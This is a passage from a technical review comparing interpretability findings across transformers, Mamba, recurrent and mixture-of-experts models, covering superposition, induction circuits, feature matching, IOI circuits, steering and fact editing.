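Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, tested the prediction by adding a router and several experts to the toy network. Each expert has its own matrix W^e with m dimensions and tries to reconstruct the whole input, and the router picks k experts at a time. They measured superposition across experts as

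features per dimension = (1/k) × sum over experts of p_e × ‖W^e‖² / m

Here ‖W^e‖², the sum of the matrix's squared entries, is roughly the number of features the expert stores, and p_e is how often the router uses that expert. A score above 1 means superposition. If a router with k = 1 uses two experts equally often, and they store 2 and 4 features, each in 2 dimensions, the score is 0.5 × 2/2 + 0.5 × 4/2 = 1.5.

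The main comparison used 100 features and 20 dimensions. The dense model had all 20 dimensions in one matrix, and the MoE models divided them among 4 experts with 5 dimensions each, 10 experts with 2, or 20 experts with 1. The superposition score was highest in the dense model and fell as the number of experts rose.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the cleaner features to network sparsity, meaning a smaller share of active experts. But that share barely varied across the three MoE models, which used 1 of 4, 2 of 10 and 5 of 20 experts. The models differed more in the number and width of their experts. The score may also be biased. The paper describes p_e both as the probability that the router uses an expert and as the expert's average routing weight, which are the same only when k is 1. For larger k, the probabilities add up to k, while the weights add up to 1. If the calculation used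 weights, it divided by k one time too many and made the models with 10 and 20 experts look cleaner than they were. This would not affect the difference between the dense model and the one with 4 experts, where k is 1.

The share of active experts did fall in a second experiment, which used two or three features and always one active expert. With a single expert, the sharp boundaries of the dense model appeared as expected. With more experts, the transitions were more gradual, and most experts stored the feature under study with much less overlap. At sparsities between about 0.48 and 0.7, some of these models switched erratically between not representing the feature, storing it in a shared dimension and giving it its own dimension. However, each added expert also added dimensions. Two one-dimensional experts can store two features without overlap, so the extra capacity could explain the cleaner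 features as well as the smaller share of active experts does.

The MoE models had cleaner features, but at every sparsity they all reconstructed their input less well than a dense model of equal total size. The gap narrowed as the number of experts grew.

Initialisation largely determined which expert stored which feature. Chaudhari and colleagues set the router's starting weights so that each of four experts received one particular feature, and after training each expert represented only that feature, cleanly. When they instead gave each expert five features in order of importance, the first expert represented four of its five cleanly, and the others represented none of theirs. When the features were assigned at random, each expert kept only the most important one it had been given. In a larger test with 1,000 experts, 539 had at least one clean feature after ordinary random initialisation,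 compared with 665 when the router started with assigned features. Experts can therefore specialise without assigned features, but fewer do, and a designer can influence which features they specialise in.

None of these networks has attention or learns language, and experts in released models look less cleanly specialized. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) found that a typical expert in gpt-oss-20b and OLMoE responds to many unrelated features.

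### Modular addition without attention

Modular addition is a useful test of finding transfer because researchers know in detail how a small transformer does it. The task is to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by p, as on a clock, where 8 + 7 gives 3. *Progress measures for grokking* (2023) showed that a small transformer turns this into rotation around a circle. It represents each number a by the sine and cosine of an angle proportional to a, and combines the two numbers with identities such as

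cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

The model does this at several frequencies, and the correct answer is the number whose angle matches the sum at all of them. Ablating individual frequencies confirmed this account. The model also showed "grokking" during training, in which a model first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right.

*A short project on Mamba*, a blog post based on about 20 hours of work, trained a minimal Mamba on a related task and found that it groks too. The project did not search for frequencies or run ablations, the methods that had revealed the trigonometric solution in transformers, so it left open whether the model uses that solution. Instead, it summarised the gate's activations over training with principal component analysis and a tensor decomposition borrowed from neuroscience. Some of the resulting components changed direction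 around the time the model began to generalise, and they differed between odd and even sums, but these correlations don't identify an algorithm.

The set-up would also have made the comparison difficult. The model only had to output whether the sum of two inputs was divisible by a prime. If both inputs are smaller than the prime, it could do this by learning which pairs of inputs have a divisible sum, without adding them. The simplified architecture also updated its state once instead of once per token, so the experiment hardly involved Mamba's recurrence.

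Better evidence comes from an ordinary recurrent network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) trained one on the transformer's modular addition problem, found the same trigonometric strategy in its weights and activations, and showed by intervening on the weights that the frequencies were needed for high accuracy. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani, in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, also describe transformers and recurrent networks as eventually converging on this strategy. The details vary even among networks without recurrence. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies found that simple feed-forward networks use about half as many frequencies as there are numbers, that transformers use far fewer, and that changing the training settings produces different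 circuits. This fits the weak version of universality, though even that version is untested for Mamba on this task.

### Which architectures learn induction

The clearest comparison between attention and recurrence uses associative recall. The model reads pairs of keys and values, such as A 2 C 3 F 9, then one of the keys again, and has to give the matching value. If the repeated key is C, the answer is 3. A transformer can solve this by induction. A previous-token head copies each key to the position of the value after it, and an induction head uses that copy to find the value paired with the requested key.

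Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained seven architectures on the task, with 32 key-value pairs per sequence, five model widths and a range of learning rates. They then replaced the relevant key with a wrong one, which removes the information needed for the answer, and restored the original activation at one position in the second layer's input. If restoring the activation at the value's position recovers the correct answer, the first layer must have moved the key there, as in induction. If restoring it at the final query recovers the answer, the first layer has already retrieved the value.

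The table shows the probability, in per cent, that the widest models assigned to the right answer. The Based model alternates short convolutions with linear attention, DeltaNet is Gated DeltaNet without the decay, and Hyena uses long convolutions.

| Architecture | Unmodified | Wrong key | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100.0 | 4.8 | 5.3 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
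| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 8.3 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Hyena | 29.9 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 29.9 |

Two architectures, H3 and BaseConv, failed to learn the task. Attention and Based solve it using induction across two layers, while Mamba and DeltaNet complete the retrieval in one. This difference would not have been visible from accuracy alone, by which Mamba would have looked like a slightly weaker version of Based.

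To see what happens within Mamba's single layer, Arora and colleagues restored the output of its short convolution at individual positions. In nine of the ten Mamba models that had learned the task to any extent, the convolution had moved the key's information to the next key. In the sequence A 2 C 3, information about A ends up at C, where the recurrence can store it together with the 2. At the query, the recurrence only has to look it up. Arora and colleagues count this as induction because the model first associates key with value and then retrieves. The finding transfers to Mamba by that definition, but not if induction requires two attention heads, or even just the key's information at the value's position. The result supports what Mamba's equations suggested, that the convolution can serve the same function as a previous-token head.

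Arora and colleagues also trained Mamba with narrower convolutions. Performance was near zero with a window of one token, which carries nothing forward, and jumped with a window of two. Hyena also has a short convolution but did poorly, so a short convolution alone isn't enough.

A second task showed that architecture alone does not determine which mechanism a model uses. In associative treecall, a grammar generates the sequence, and the distance between a key and its value varies. Even without its convolution, Mamba learned this task, with the widest model reaching 93.4%, and it did so using two-layer induction, much as attention does.

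### How much depends on the convolution

Other experiments also suggest that the convolution is important. In *From Markov to Laplace*, Bondaschi, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict sequences in which each token depends on the one or few before it. The probabilities differ between sequences, so the best strategy is to count which tokens followed the current context earlier in the sequence. A one-layer Mamba learned to match this strategy, while a transformer needed two layers. Mamba failed without its convolution, and a simplified version that kept the convolution but dropped the gate and other nonlinear steps did as well as the full model.

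Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Achilles' Heel of Mamba*, intervened on trained models instead. Their task was to apply two operations to a number, with all three given as adjacent tokens. Blocking the recurrence from carrying these tokens' information forward left nearly all answers unchanged, while copying in the convolution's output from another sequence changed the answer to match that sequence. This shows that Mamba uses the convolution for information within its short reach, but provides little evidence about information from further back. Mamba also had trouble matching a three-number sequence with its reverse, which a transformer did easily. Chen and colleagues traced this weakness to the convolution, which weights tokens by their order. Giving the recurrence a path around the convolution, along with position information, greatly improved Mamba's performance.

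However, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba can manage recall without the convolution. In their version of the task, where the model must recall several values per sequence, a one-layer Mamba scored 99% with the convolution and 98% without it. Mamba succeeded only in a narrow range of learning rates, which a coarse search can miss, so a model that seems to need its convolution may only have been trained at the wrong learning rate. Adding a convolution to one-layer attention raised its score from 2% to 99%, which shows that a convolution can replace the transformer's first layer on this task.

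Part of the conflict comes from comparing two kinds of experiment. Restoring activations shows what a trained model uses, while removing a part before training shows whether a model can learn the task without it. Mamba may well use its convolution when it has one and learn another solution otherwise. But Arora and colleagues also removed the convolution before training, and their models failed at recall even though they tried many learning rates, so the results still conflict.

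In *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, Boesch and Wee (2026) changed one component at a time in very small models, each with a recurrent state of 1,024 numbers. At the same learning rate, adding a convolution raised recall from 0.52 to 0.98 in Gated DeltaNet and from 0.15 to 0.59 in Mamba-2. After tuning, Gated DeltaNet reached 0.87 without the convolution, so the convolution had helped largely by making the model easier to train. Mamba-2 without the convolution still reached only 0.17 after tuning, although Boesch and Wee note that their version of it trains less well than the official one. With a larger state, every design solved the task. The convolution's importance depends on the recurrence, the tuning and how scarce memory is, so a result from one small Mamba is weak evidence about a large one with ample memory.

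### Adding a second modality

In *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers on artificial data. Each model receives labelled examples and has to label a new item by finding the example that matches it. The researchers first trained the models on one kind of input, which stood in for text, and then added a second kind through a projector, as many vision-language models do with images.

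The model kept and adapted the induction circuit from the first stage. Disabling the previous-token head cut accuracy from 97% to 20%, and disabling the induction head cut it to 6%. During the second stage, the strength of the induction head tracked accuracy most closely, while the previous-token head changed little. When Huang and colleagues instead trained on both inputs together from the start, the model became more sensitive to variety in the second input than in the first, the reverse of their earlier result. They think the circuit then formed around the second input because that input sits next to the label. Models trained with early fusion, such as Qwen3.5, may therefore not reuse a text circuit in this way.

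Huang and colleagues also checked their account in a released model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Four of its five strongest previous-token heads were among the top ten in the text model it was built from. Disabling its five strongest induction heads lowered accuracy on a two-choice image task from 74% to 58% (guessing gives 50%). The drop is in the same direction as in the small models, but it amounts to only eight of 50 answers. Huang and colleagues call the link to large models a "qualitative bridge".

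## Comparisons of matched models on the same task

Models trained from scratch on artificial tasks show which mechanisms an architecture can learn. To find out which mechanisms it learns from ordinary text, researchers compare released language models that are as similar as possible apart from their architecture. Two such comparisons seem to disagree. In one, researchers matched features between a transformer and Mamba and found that they were almost as similar as features matched between two transformers trained from different random seeds. In the other, researchers looked for circuits in two dense transformers and an MoE model and found that each model depended on different heads for the same task.

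### Matching features between a transformer and Mamba

Wang, Ge and colleagues compared the SAE features of Pythia-160M with those of Mamba-130M. The models are close in size and were both trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. They also share a tokenizer, so researchers can compare their activations token by token. One SAE after every layer gave about 295,000 features for Pythia, which has 12 layers, and twice as many for Mamba, which has 24.

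The researchers ran a million tokens through both models and recorded how strongly each feature responded to each token. They then gave every Pythia feature a matching score:

score of feature i = highest value of corr(i, j) over all Mamba features j

Here corr is the Pearson correlation between the two features' activations. It is 1 if they rise and fall in exact proportion and near 0 if they are unrelated. The best match can come from any Mamba layer. Picking the best of some 590,000 candidates inflates the score, so the researchers also matched Pythia's features against a random dictionary of the same size and sparsity. The average score for those matches was below 0.2.

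A mismatch can come from randomness in training the SAEs or the language models, as well as from differences in architecture. Wang, Ge and colleagues measured both effects of randomness by comparing two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model, and then two Pythia models trained from different seeds.

| Comparison | What differs | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model, two sets of SAEs | SAE training | 0.806 |
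| Two Pythia models | SAE training, model seed | 0.725 |
| Pythia and Mamba | SAE training, model training, architecture | 0.681 |

Even two SAEs trained on the same activations score 0.19 below a perfect match. Retraining the language model lowers the score by another 0.08, and switching to Mamba lowers it by a further 0.04. In their 2024 preprint, Wang, Ge and colleagues reported scores that were higher overall (0.81, 0.76 and 0.74) but in the same order, measured on a different text collection.

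Raw neurons match much less well than SAE features. Fewer than 15% of neurons scored above 0.4, while more than 55% of SAE features scored above 0.7. The average similarity score between Pythia's feed-forward neurons and Mamba's nearest equivalent was 0.291, against 0.078 for a random baseline, so the preprint's description of this as almost no similarity is a little too strong.

The result held with a different type of SAE, with larger dictionaries and on computer code. It also held for models of 2.8 billion parameters, where the three scores were 0.878, 0.847 and 0.792. But at that size, switching architecture lowered the score more than retraining did (by 0.055 against 0.031), the reverse of the result for the small models. Scores were lower for RWKV, another recurrent design, at 0.61 when the researchers looked for Pythia's features in RWKV and 0.49 in the other direction. They suspect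 that poorer SAEs may be part of the reason.

The direction of the search also affects the comparison with Mamba. Looking for Mamba's features in Pythia gave a score of 0.74, which is higher than the score between two Pythia models. Mamba is unlikely to be more similar to Pythia than another Pythia model is. Wang, Ge and colleagues attribute the high score to Mamba having a larger share of simple features, which are easy to match.

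### Why simple features match best

Features with scores near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark, a digit or a word ending. Both models receive the same tokens, so any two detectors for an opening bracket are active in the same places.

A feature with a broader theme can get a low score even when the other model has a close equivalent. Suppose two features are active on the same two tokens out of ten, one with strengths 3 and 1 and the other with 1 and 3. Their correlation is only 0.52. Among the real pairs, features for the phrase "more or less" scored 0.83. A Pythia feature for kinds of intellectual works scored 0.36 with a Mamba feature for longer words related to books, videos and events.

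To check this pattern, the researchers had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity. Simpler features had higher scores, both between Pythia and Mamba and between the two Pythia models. Scores also fell in later layers, where features tend to be more complex. Most features scoring below about 0.2 had no recognisable meaning.

The average score therefore partly measures how well the two models represent the current token, which any language model has to do. Comparing each feature's score in Mamba with its score in the second Pythia corrects for some of this, because complex features also match poorly in the second Pythia. The two scores were within 0.05 for more than 60% of features. This is good evidence that most features an SAE finds in Pythia have counterparts in Mamba.

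The features that failed to match are harder to interpret. A low score can mean that Mamba lacks the feature, or that it has the feature but responds most strongly to different examples. Wang, Ge and colleagues could not identify any feature specific to one architecture. They warn that crosscoders, dictionaries trained on two models at once to separate shared features from unique ones, can mislabel shared features as unique for the same reason. Correlations also do not show whether either model uses the matched features, so the researchers turned to interventions.

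### Induction in Mamba, one token late

One study used path patching to trace induction through Mamba-130M on random sequences of the form A B … A. The corrupted prompts replaced B with a different token. Patching the recurrent state of layer 17 (counting from 0) just before the second A lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. Patching most other layers had little effect, though layer 20 lowered it by up to 2, as did layer 12 when the two As were at least 64 tokens apart.

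In the sequence A B C … A, B entered the state of layer 17 at C. Patching the input to the state at C lowered B's score by 9 to 17 logits, while patching it at B had no effect. The short convolution had carried both A and B forward to C. Corrupting either one at the convolution's input lowered the score by 8 logits or more.

Mamba writes a token into its state at the next position, which Wang, Ge and colleagues call the off-by-one pattern. They do not know why this happens. The equations don't require the delay, since the convolution could combine A with B at B's own position. The delay is probably not specific to one model, because Arora and colleagues found much the same thing in their small Mamba models. Wang, Ge and colleagues also saw it in an early look at IOI, where each name affected the answer through the state input at the token after it. Researchers have since traced a fuller Mamba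 circuit for that task.

The delay matters when moving a patching experiment from a transformer to Mamba. In GPT-2, a researcher can sensibly patch a name's representation at the name itself. A researcher who patched Mamba's state input there would see no change and might conclude that the layer doesn't use names, when the effect appears one token later.

Wang, Ge and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same induction algorithm. The steps are the same, but different components carry them out, as in Arora and colleagues' small models. Because the experiments only broke the circuit, they show that layer 17 is necessary for much of the effect, but not that it would be sufficient without the other layers. The researchers describe their circuit comparison as qualitative.

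### One recipe for three larger models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, compared circuits in three models that each use about a billion parameters per token. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense. OLMoE 1B-7B is an MoE model with 7 billion total parameters and a router that picks 8 of 64 experts for each token. All three have ordinary attention heads, so Xu could use the same method on each.

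Xu started from an attention pattern that the task might require, such as name-mover heads attending to the correct name. Xu measured how much more each head attended to the relevant position than it would if it spread its attention evenly, and kept the most selective heads. Xu then ablated these heads together, replacing their outputs with averages over the prompts, and compared the loss of accuracy with the effect of ablating randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

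Besides IOI, there were three tasks. In "greater-than", the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. In "successor", it continues a sequence such as the days of the week. In "variable binding", it reads where two people live and must name one person's city.

The table shows which heads mattered most in each case and how removing them changed accuracy, in percentage points. "Task heads" are the five heads that best fit the pattern Xu expected for that task.

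| Task | Pythia 1B (dense) | OLMo 1B (dense) | OLMoE 1B-7B (MoE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token heads, −82 | S-inhibition heads, −32 | Name-mover heads, −18 |
| Greater-than | Task heads, −69 | None; task heads only narrow the margin | Previous-token heads, −6 (task heads −5) |
| Successor | Task heads, −38 (previous-token heads −28) | Task heads, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Variable binding | Removing task heads adds 37 | Previous-token heads, −32 (task heads −27) | Previous-token heads, −38 |

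The grid shows that a researcher can't assume that the most important type of head in one model will be the most important in the next. But Xu overstates the variety by saying that no two of the grid's 12 cells have the same most important heads with a comparable effect. On variable binding, OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads, with losses of 32 and 38 points.

The variable binding result for Pythia shows that attention patterns can be misleading. Accuracy rose from 49% to 86% when Xu ablated the five heads that seemed best suited to the task. Four of them attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, a common default for heads that are otherwise inactive, and they apparently interfered with the heads that performed the task. When Xu excluded such heads and ablated the next five candidates, accuracy fell by 16 points. Excluding first-token heads failed in OLMo, where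 some of them performed the task. Xu therefore recommends ablating the selected heads one by one in every model.

Results for induction were more consistent. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, found three induction heads in Pythia 1B, three in OLMo and four in OLMoE, and removing them nearly eliminated correct answers in each model. Removing the previous-token heads had the same effect, as expected if the models use the standard two-step circuit. An MoE model can evidently keep that circuit, which is unsurprising because it keeps attention. But the models answered only 1% to 5% of these random-token prompts correctly before any heads were removed. In OLMoE, removing random heads from the same layers also lowered accuracy from 4.8% to 1.3%, so the effect in that model is less specific to the induction heads.

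### Three outcomes on IOI

All three models gave the correct name a higher score than the wrong one on over 99% of IOI prompts. OLMoE's accuracy was much lower because its top prediction was not a name on about 41% of prompts. The next table shows the change in accuracy after each ablation. Brackets show the mean and standard deviation of the random control where Xu repeated it ten times.

| | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
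|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before ablation | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover heads | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| S-inhibition heads | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |

In Pythia, the previous-token heads are crucial. The name-mover heads seem dispensable, but removing them together with the S-inhibition heads cut accuracy to 38% and made the wrong name more likely than the right one. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads left accuracy unchanged but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. Because accuracy alone doesn't show such effects, the 26-point gain from removing OLMoE's previous-token heads is hard to interpret. The removal may have made the model better at telling the names apart, or may only have made other words less likely.

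The random controls vary a lot. Xu describes the name-mover effect in OLMoE as 34 times the random one, but the ratio is that large mainly because the average random effect was close to zero. The effect is about 3.4 standard deviations from the mean of the ten random draws. The S-inhibition effects in Pythia and OLMo are 3.9 and 2.7 standard deviations away, so these are probably real as well. OLMo's name-mover effect is less than one standard deviation away, so it is weak evidence. In the companion paper, Xu found even wider variation on induction in Pythia 1B, where accuracy started at 4% and ended between 0.65% and 36%, depending on which random heads were removed.

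Even where the effects are real, they do not show that the models use different algorithms. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, the four groups of heads in the table carry out successive steps. Removing a step does the most damage when the model has no other way to perform it, and which step that is could differ between models that all follow the same steps. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over when name-mover heads are removed, so Xu's recipe could well have classified the name-movers as unimportant.

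Pythia doesn't fit that account perfectly either. If its previous-token heads worked through induction heads, removing the induction heads should also have hurt performance, but it lowered the score by only one point. Perhaps other heads compensated, or the information took another route. Removing the previous-token heads probably didn't damage the model in general, because it did not affect the greater-than task at all. The choice of average could also have hidden some effects. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so an average over such prompts still contains the signal that some name is repeated. Wang, Variengien and colleagues avoided this by averaging over sentences with three different names. Path patching between the groups of heads would show whether the three models connect them in the same way, but Xu did not trace those connections.

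### Does GPT-2 small solve the task?

Xu reports that GPT-2 small fails at IOI, getting 13% of prompts right and preferring the correct name on only 57%, where chance would give 50%. This contradicts Wang, Variengien and colleagues, whose paper made the task famous. They found that the model prefers the correct name on 99.3% of prompts and gives it an average probability of 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, a later audit, also found that the model gets most prompts right.

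The two sets of figures most likely come from different models. The "GPT-2 124M" in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* has GPT-2 small's design but not OpenAI's weights. It is a reproduction trained with nanoGPT, an open-source training codebase, on a collection of web text, FineWeb-10B. If Xu also used this reproduction for IOI, both sets of figures can be right. The prompts are unlikely to explain the difference, since Xu's sentences follow almost the same template as the standard example.

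The mix-up led Xu to state wrongly that IOI only becomes solvable at around a billion parameters, when OpenAI's much smaller GPT-2 small solves it. It also left the comparison without a useful check. Running the recipe on OpenAI's model, where the circuit is known in detail, would have shown how well the recipe recovers a known answer.

### Do MoE models depend on previous-token heads?

In OLMoE, previous-token heads mattered most on three of the four tasks. Xu hypothesizes that MoE models in general build more complex circuits on top of these heads because computation spread over changing experts needs a stable way to pass information between positions. IOI would be an exception because it mainly requires copying a name to the end of the sentence. Xu predicts that other MoE models, such as Mixtral and DBRX, will show the same pattern.

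The evidence that OLMoE depends more on previous-token heads than on task-specific heads is weak. On greater-than, removing the previous-token heads lowered the score by 6.0 points and removing the task-specific heads lowered it by 4.6, but the first group had eight heads and the second only five. Removing the task-specific heads had a slightly larger effect on the logit margin. The effects are much larger for successor and variable binding, but the ten-draw controls cover only the task-specific heads. Many previous-token heads are also in early layers, where Xu found that removing almost any heads can be destructive.

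Dense models also sometimes rely on previous-token heads, and the largest such effect in the grid is Pythia's 82-point loss on IOI. Previous-token heads rank first in five of the 12 cells. If those five cells were placed at random, there would be about a 45% chance that one of the three models had at least three of them, and about a 15% chance that OLMoE did.

The models also differ in their training data. Xu treats OLMo and OLMoE as a matched pair, both trained on the DCLM dataset. But according to the *Model Card for OLMo 1B July 2024* (2024), which describes the version Xu used, its developers trained it on an improved version of Dolma, a different dataset. Any difference between the two models could therefore come from the data rather than the use of experts. It could also come from chance, since each model comes from a single training run.

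Chance can strongly affect where a circuit forms. Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter transformer six times, changing only the random seed. Each time, the model had to recall a code word from earlier in the text. In one run, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from 84% to 15%, while removing all 32 heads in the last two layers lowered it by less than two points. In another run, removing four heads in the last two layers cut accuracy from 53% to 27%. Nobody has retrained the billion-parameter models to see whether their most important type of head would also change.

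### Whether features can match while circuits differ

Two models can have the same features but different circuits, because many sets of heads could produce or use a feature such as "this name has already appeared". In a mild example from Wang, Ge and colleagues' results, Mamba shares most of Pythia's features but performs induction within one layer.

A stronger case would need both measurements on the same models. Xu did not compare features, so it is unclear whether OLMo and OLMoE represent a repeated name in the same way. Training SAEs on all three of Xu's models would help to settle this. If a feature for the repeated name matched across them, and suppressing it had the same effect on the answer in each, then the models would be implementing the same algorithm with different heads. If the feature matched but only some of the models used it, their algorithms would differ.

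Neither study gives much reason to think that experts change how a model solves IOI. The two dense transformers, Pythia and OLMo, differ from each other on that task about as much as either differs from the MoE model, so Pythia's IOI circuit would be hard to reuse even in OLMo.

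## Interventions in state-space and other recurrent models

Feature matching suggests that Mamba represents much of the same information as a transformer, but only interventions can show whether it uses those representations in the same way. In 2024, the year after Mamba's release, three groups repeated well-known transformer experiments on it. The first steered models and read out their hidden answers, the second located and edited facts, and the third looked for a circuit for indirect object identification (IOI). The tests become more demanding in that order, since steering needs only one effective direction, while a circuit has to account for the whole computation from input to answer.

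### Steering and hidden answers

In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tried three methods on Mamba and RWKV. For steering, they compared a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba with BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size that shares its pretraining data, and RWKV 7B with Llama 2 7B. The test questions each had two possible answers, one of which displayed a behaviour such as sycophancy or resistance to being shut down. The steering vector for a behaviour was

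steering vector = mean activation when the answer shows the behaviour − mean activation when it does not

Adding multiples of this steering vector to the residual stream changed the recurrent models' behaviour, though often less than it changed the transformers'. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM, and sycophancy hardly changed in either. RWKV responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more predictably, whereas stronger steering did not always produce a larger effect in Llama 2.

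Paulo and colleagues had expected recurrent models to be easier to steer, because information about earlier tokens reaches later ones through a compressed state. They computed the same difference for the state and added it there. This also changed the models' behaviour, but steering the state and the residual stream together worked only slightly better than steering one of them. They suggest that this is because changing the residual stream already alters the state. A practical advantage of steering the state is that a single addition just before the reply can affect everything after it. In one example, a vector computed from the instructions "Use French" and "Write in English" made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. The paper gives several such samples but no success rate.

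The second method, the tuned lens, predicted the final output better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved with depth, as in transformers. But in Mamba's earliest layers, both lenses mostly return the current input token. Mamba uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors and to score the output, so an analyst could mistake the returned token for an early prediction.

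For the third method, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on 11 types of question to answer correctly when the prompt mentioned "Alice" and wrongly when it mentioned "Bob". They trained linear probes for the correct answer on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. The score is the probability that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. A logistic-regression probe averaged 0.76 in Mamba and 0.69 in BTLM. In both models it was nearly perfect on sentiment and no better than guessing on squaring numbers. A detector for flagging Bob prompts as unusual scored slightly lower in Mamba (0.79) than in BTLM (0.84).

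These results show that the methods transfer, which is unsurprising because all three need little more than a residual stream. Paulo and colleagues did not look for circuits, and they suggested that later work study the recurrent state further.

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, translated the recurrent states of three generations of Mamba into words. To build the translation, they measured how small changes to a layer's state affect the final residual stream and averaged the effect over 1,000 passages. They then gave the models prompts that require an unstated intermediate concept and scored, from 0 to 1, how highly the translation ranked that concept. In Mamba-2, the state scored higher than the residual stream on all six types of task, for example 0.795 against 0.460 on the order of arithmetic operations. An analyst who reads only Mamba's residual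 stream therefore misses information held in the state.

Wang and Reid could also make a model name a different concept by editing only its state. Their edits were much less reliable when the model had to reason from the new concept. For example, if a question asks for the language of a country that it describes but does not name, an edit that replaces Brazil with Mexico should make the model answer "Spanish". Edits of this kind often made the model output the inserted concept, here "Mexico", so steering can evidently put a word into the output without changing the reasoning that should depend on it.

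### Locating and editing facts

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), tested whether Mamba retrieves facts in the same places as a transformer. They compared Mamba-2.8B, which is an original Mamba and not a Mamba-2 despite its name, with Pythia-2.8B. In a prompt such as "Michael Jordan professionally played", they replaced the subject with Pelé, so that the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They then restored activations from the original run and measured

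effect = (p_restored − p_swapped) / (p_original − p_swapped)

where p is the probability of "basketball". An effect of 1 means full recovery. Over 400 facts, restoring the residual stream worked at two sites. One was the last token of the subject, in early and middle layers, and the other was the last token of the prompt, in late layers. Earlier researchers had found the same two sites in GPT models.

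In transformers, the feed-forward layers have their effect at the subject and attention has its effect at the end of the prompt. In Mamba, the output of the recurrence also mattered only at the end, but no component specialised in the subject. The gate came closest, but its effect was very weak.

To edit facts, Sharma and colleagues used ROME, a method that treats a weight matrix W as a look-up table. Given a vector k that represents the subject, the matrix returns Wk. ROME finds a vector v that would make the model give the new answer, then adds a small matrix Δ so that (W + Δ)k ≈ v. In a transformer, W belongs to a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no such layer, so they tried editing the matrix that feeds the recurrence, the one that feeds the gate and the one that produces the block's output. On 2,000 facts, edits to any of the three could work in a range of early and middle layers. The output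 matrix was best overall, and its edits carried over to rephrased questions and left most of the related facts unchanged. Edits to the gate's matrix failed abruptly in some middle layers.

Successful edits are weak evidence about where a model stores a fact. As Sharma and colleagues note, the best layers for editing in transformers are not necessarily the ones that patching identifies. Editing the output matrix could override a fact even if the model stored that fact elsewhere.

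Their results for the two models were closer when they tested how the models decode facts. They approximated each relation, such as a country's capital, with one linear map from the subject's representation to the answer. The maps reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. In both models, the maps did poorly on relations with many possible answers.

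Attention knockout shows how factual information moves between tokens by blocking the connections between them. Sharma and colleagues used a coarser version that cuts a token off from all later ones, while Endy and colleagues blocked single connections, using 672 facts that all their models recalled correctly. When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token from reading the subject in late-middle layers, the probability of the right answer fell in GPT-2, Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. They also split Mamba's channels by how fast they forget. Blocking only the slowest third did about as much damage as blocking all of them, while blocking the fastest third did almost none.

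Other connections differed between architectures. Unlike the Mamba models, GPT-2 depended on the first token. GPT-2 also used information from the words that specify the relation, such as "is owned by", mostly in very early layers, whereas Mamba used it in later ones. Sharma and colleagues had found that these words matter in Mamba's early-middle layers. The two findings are compatible because Sharma and colleagues' method also blocked information on its way to intermediate tokens.

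When Endy and colleagues blocked information flow from the last token to itself in the final layers of Mamba-1, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. This result remains unexplained. Knockouts in those layers evidently do more than remove information, so their effects are hard to interpret.

### An IOI circuit in Mamba

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, attempted the hardest of the three tests. They used a 370-million-parameter Mamba with 48 layers, which completed about 96% of their prompts correctly. Each prompt had three names. In one, Isaac, Lucas and Lauren go to an office, and the model has to complete a second sentence, in which Lauren and Isaac give someone a necklace, with the name "Lucas".

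Patching a layer's input with activations from a prompt with one name changed had the largest effect at layers 0 and 39. To see which layers move information between tokens, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso first gave every layer's convolution input from the changed prompt, so that no layer could carry the correct names forward. They then restored whichever layer helped most, and repeated this until accuracy reached about 90%. They always restored layer 39 first, and every final set also included layer 15. Layer 0 was absent from 82% of the sets, which suggests that it mostly processes each token separately.

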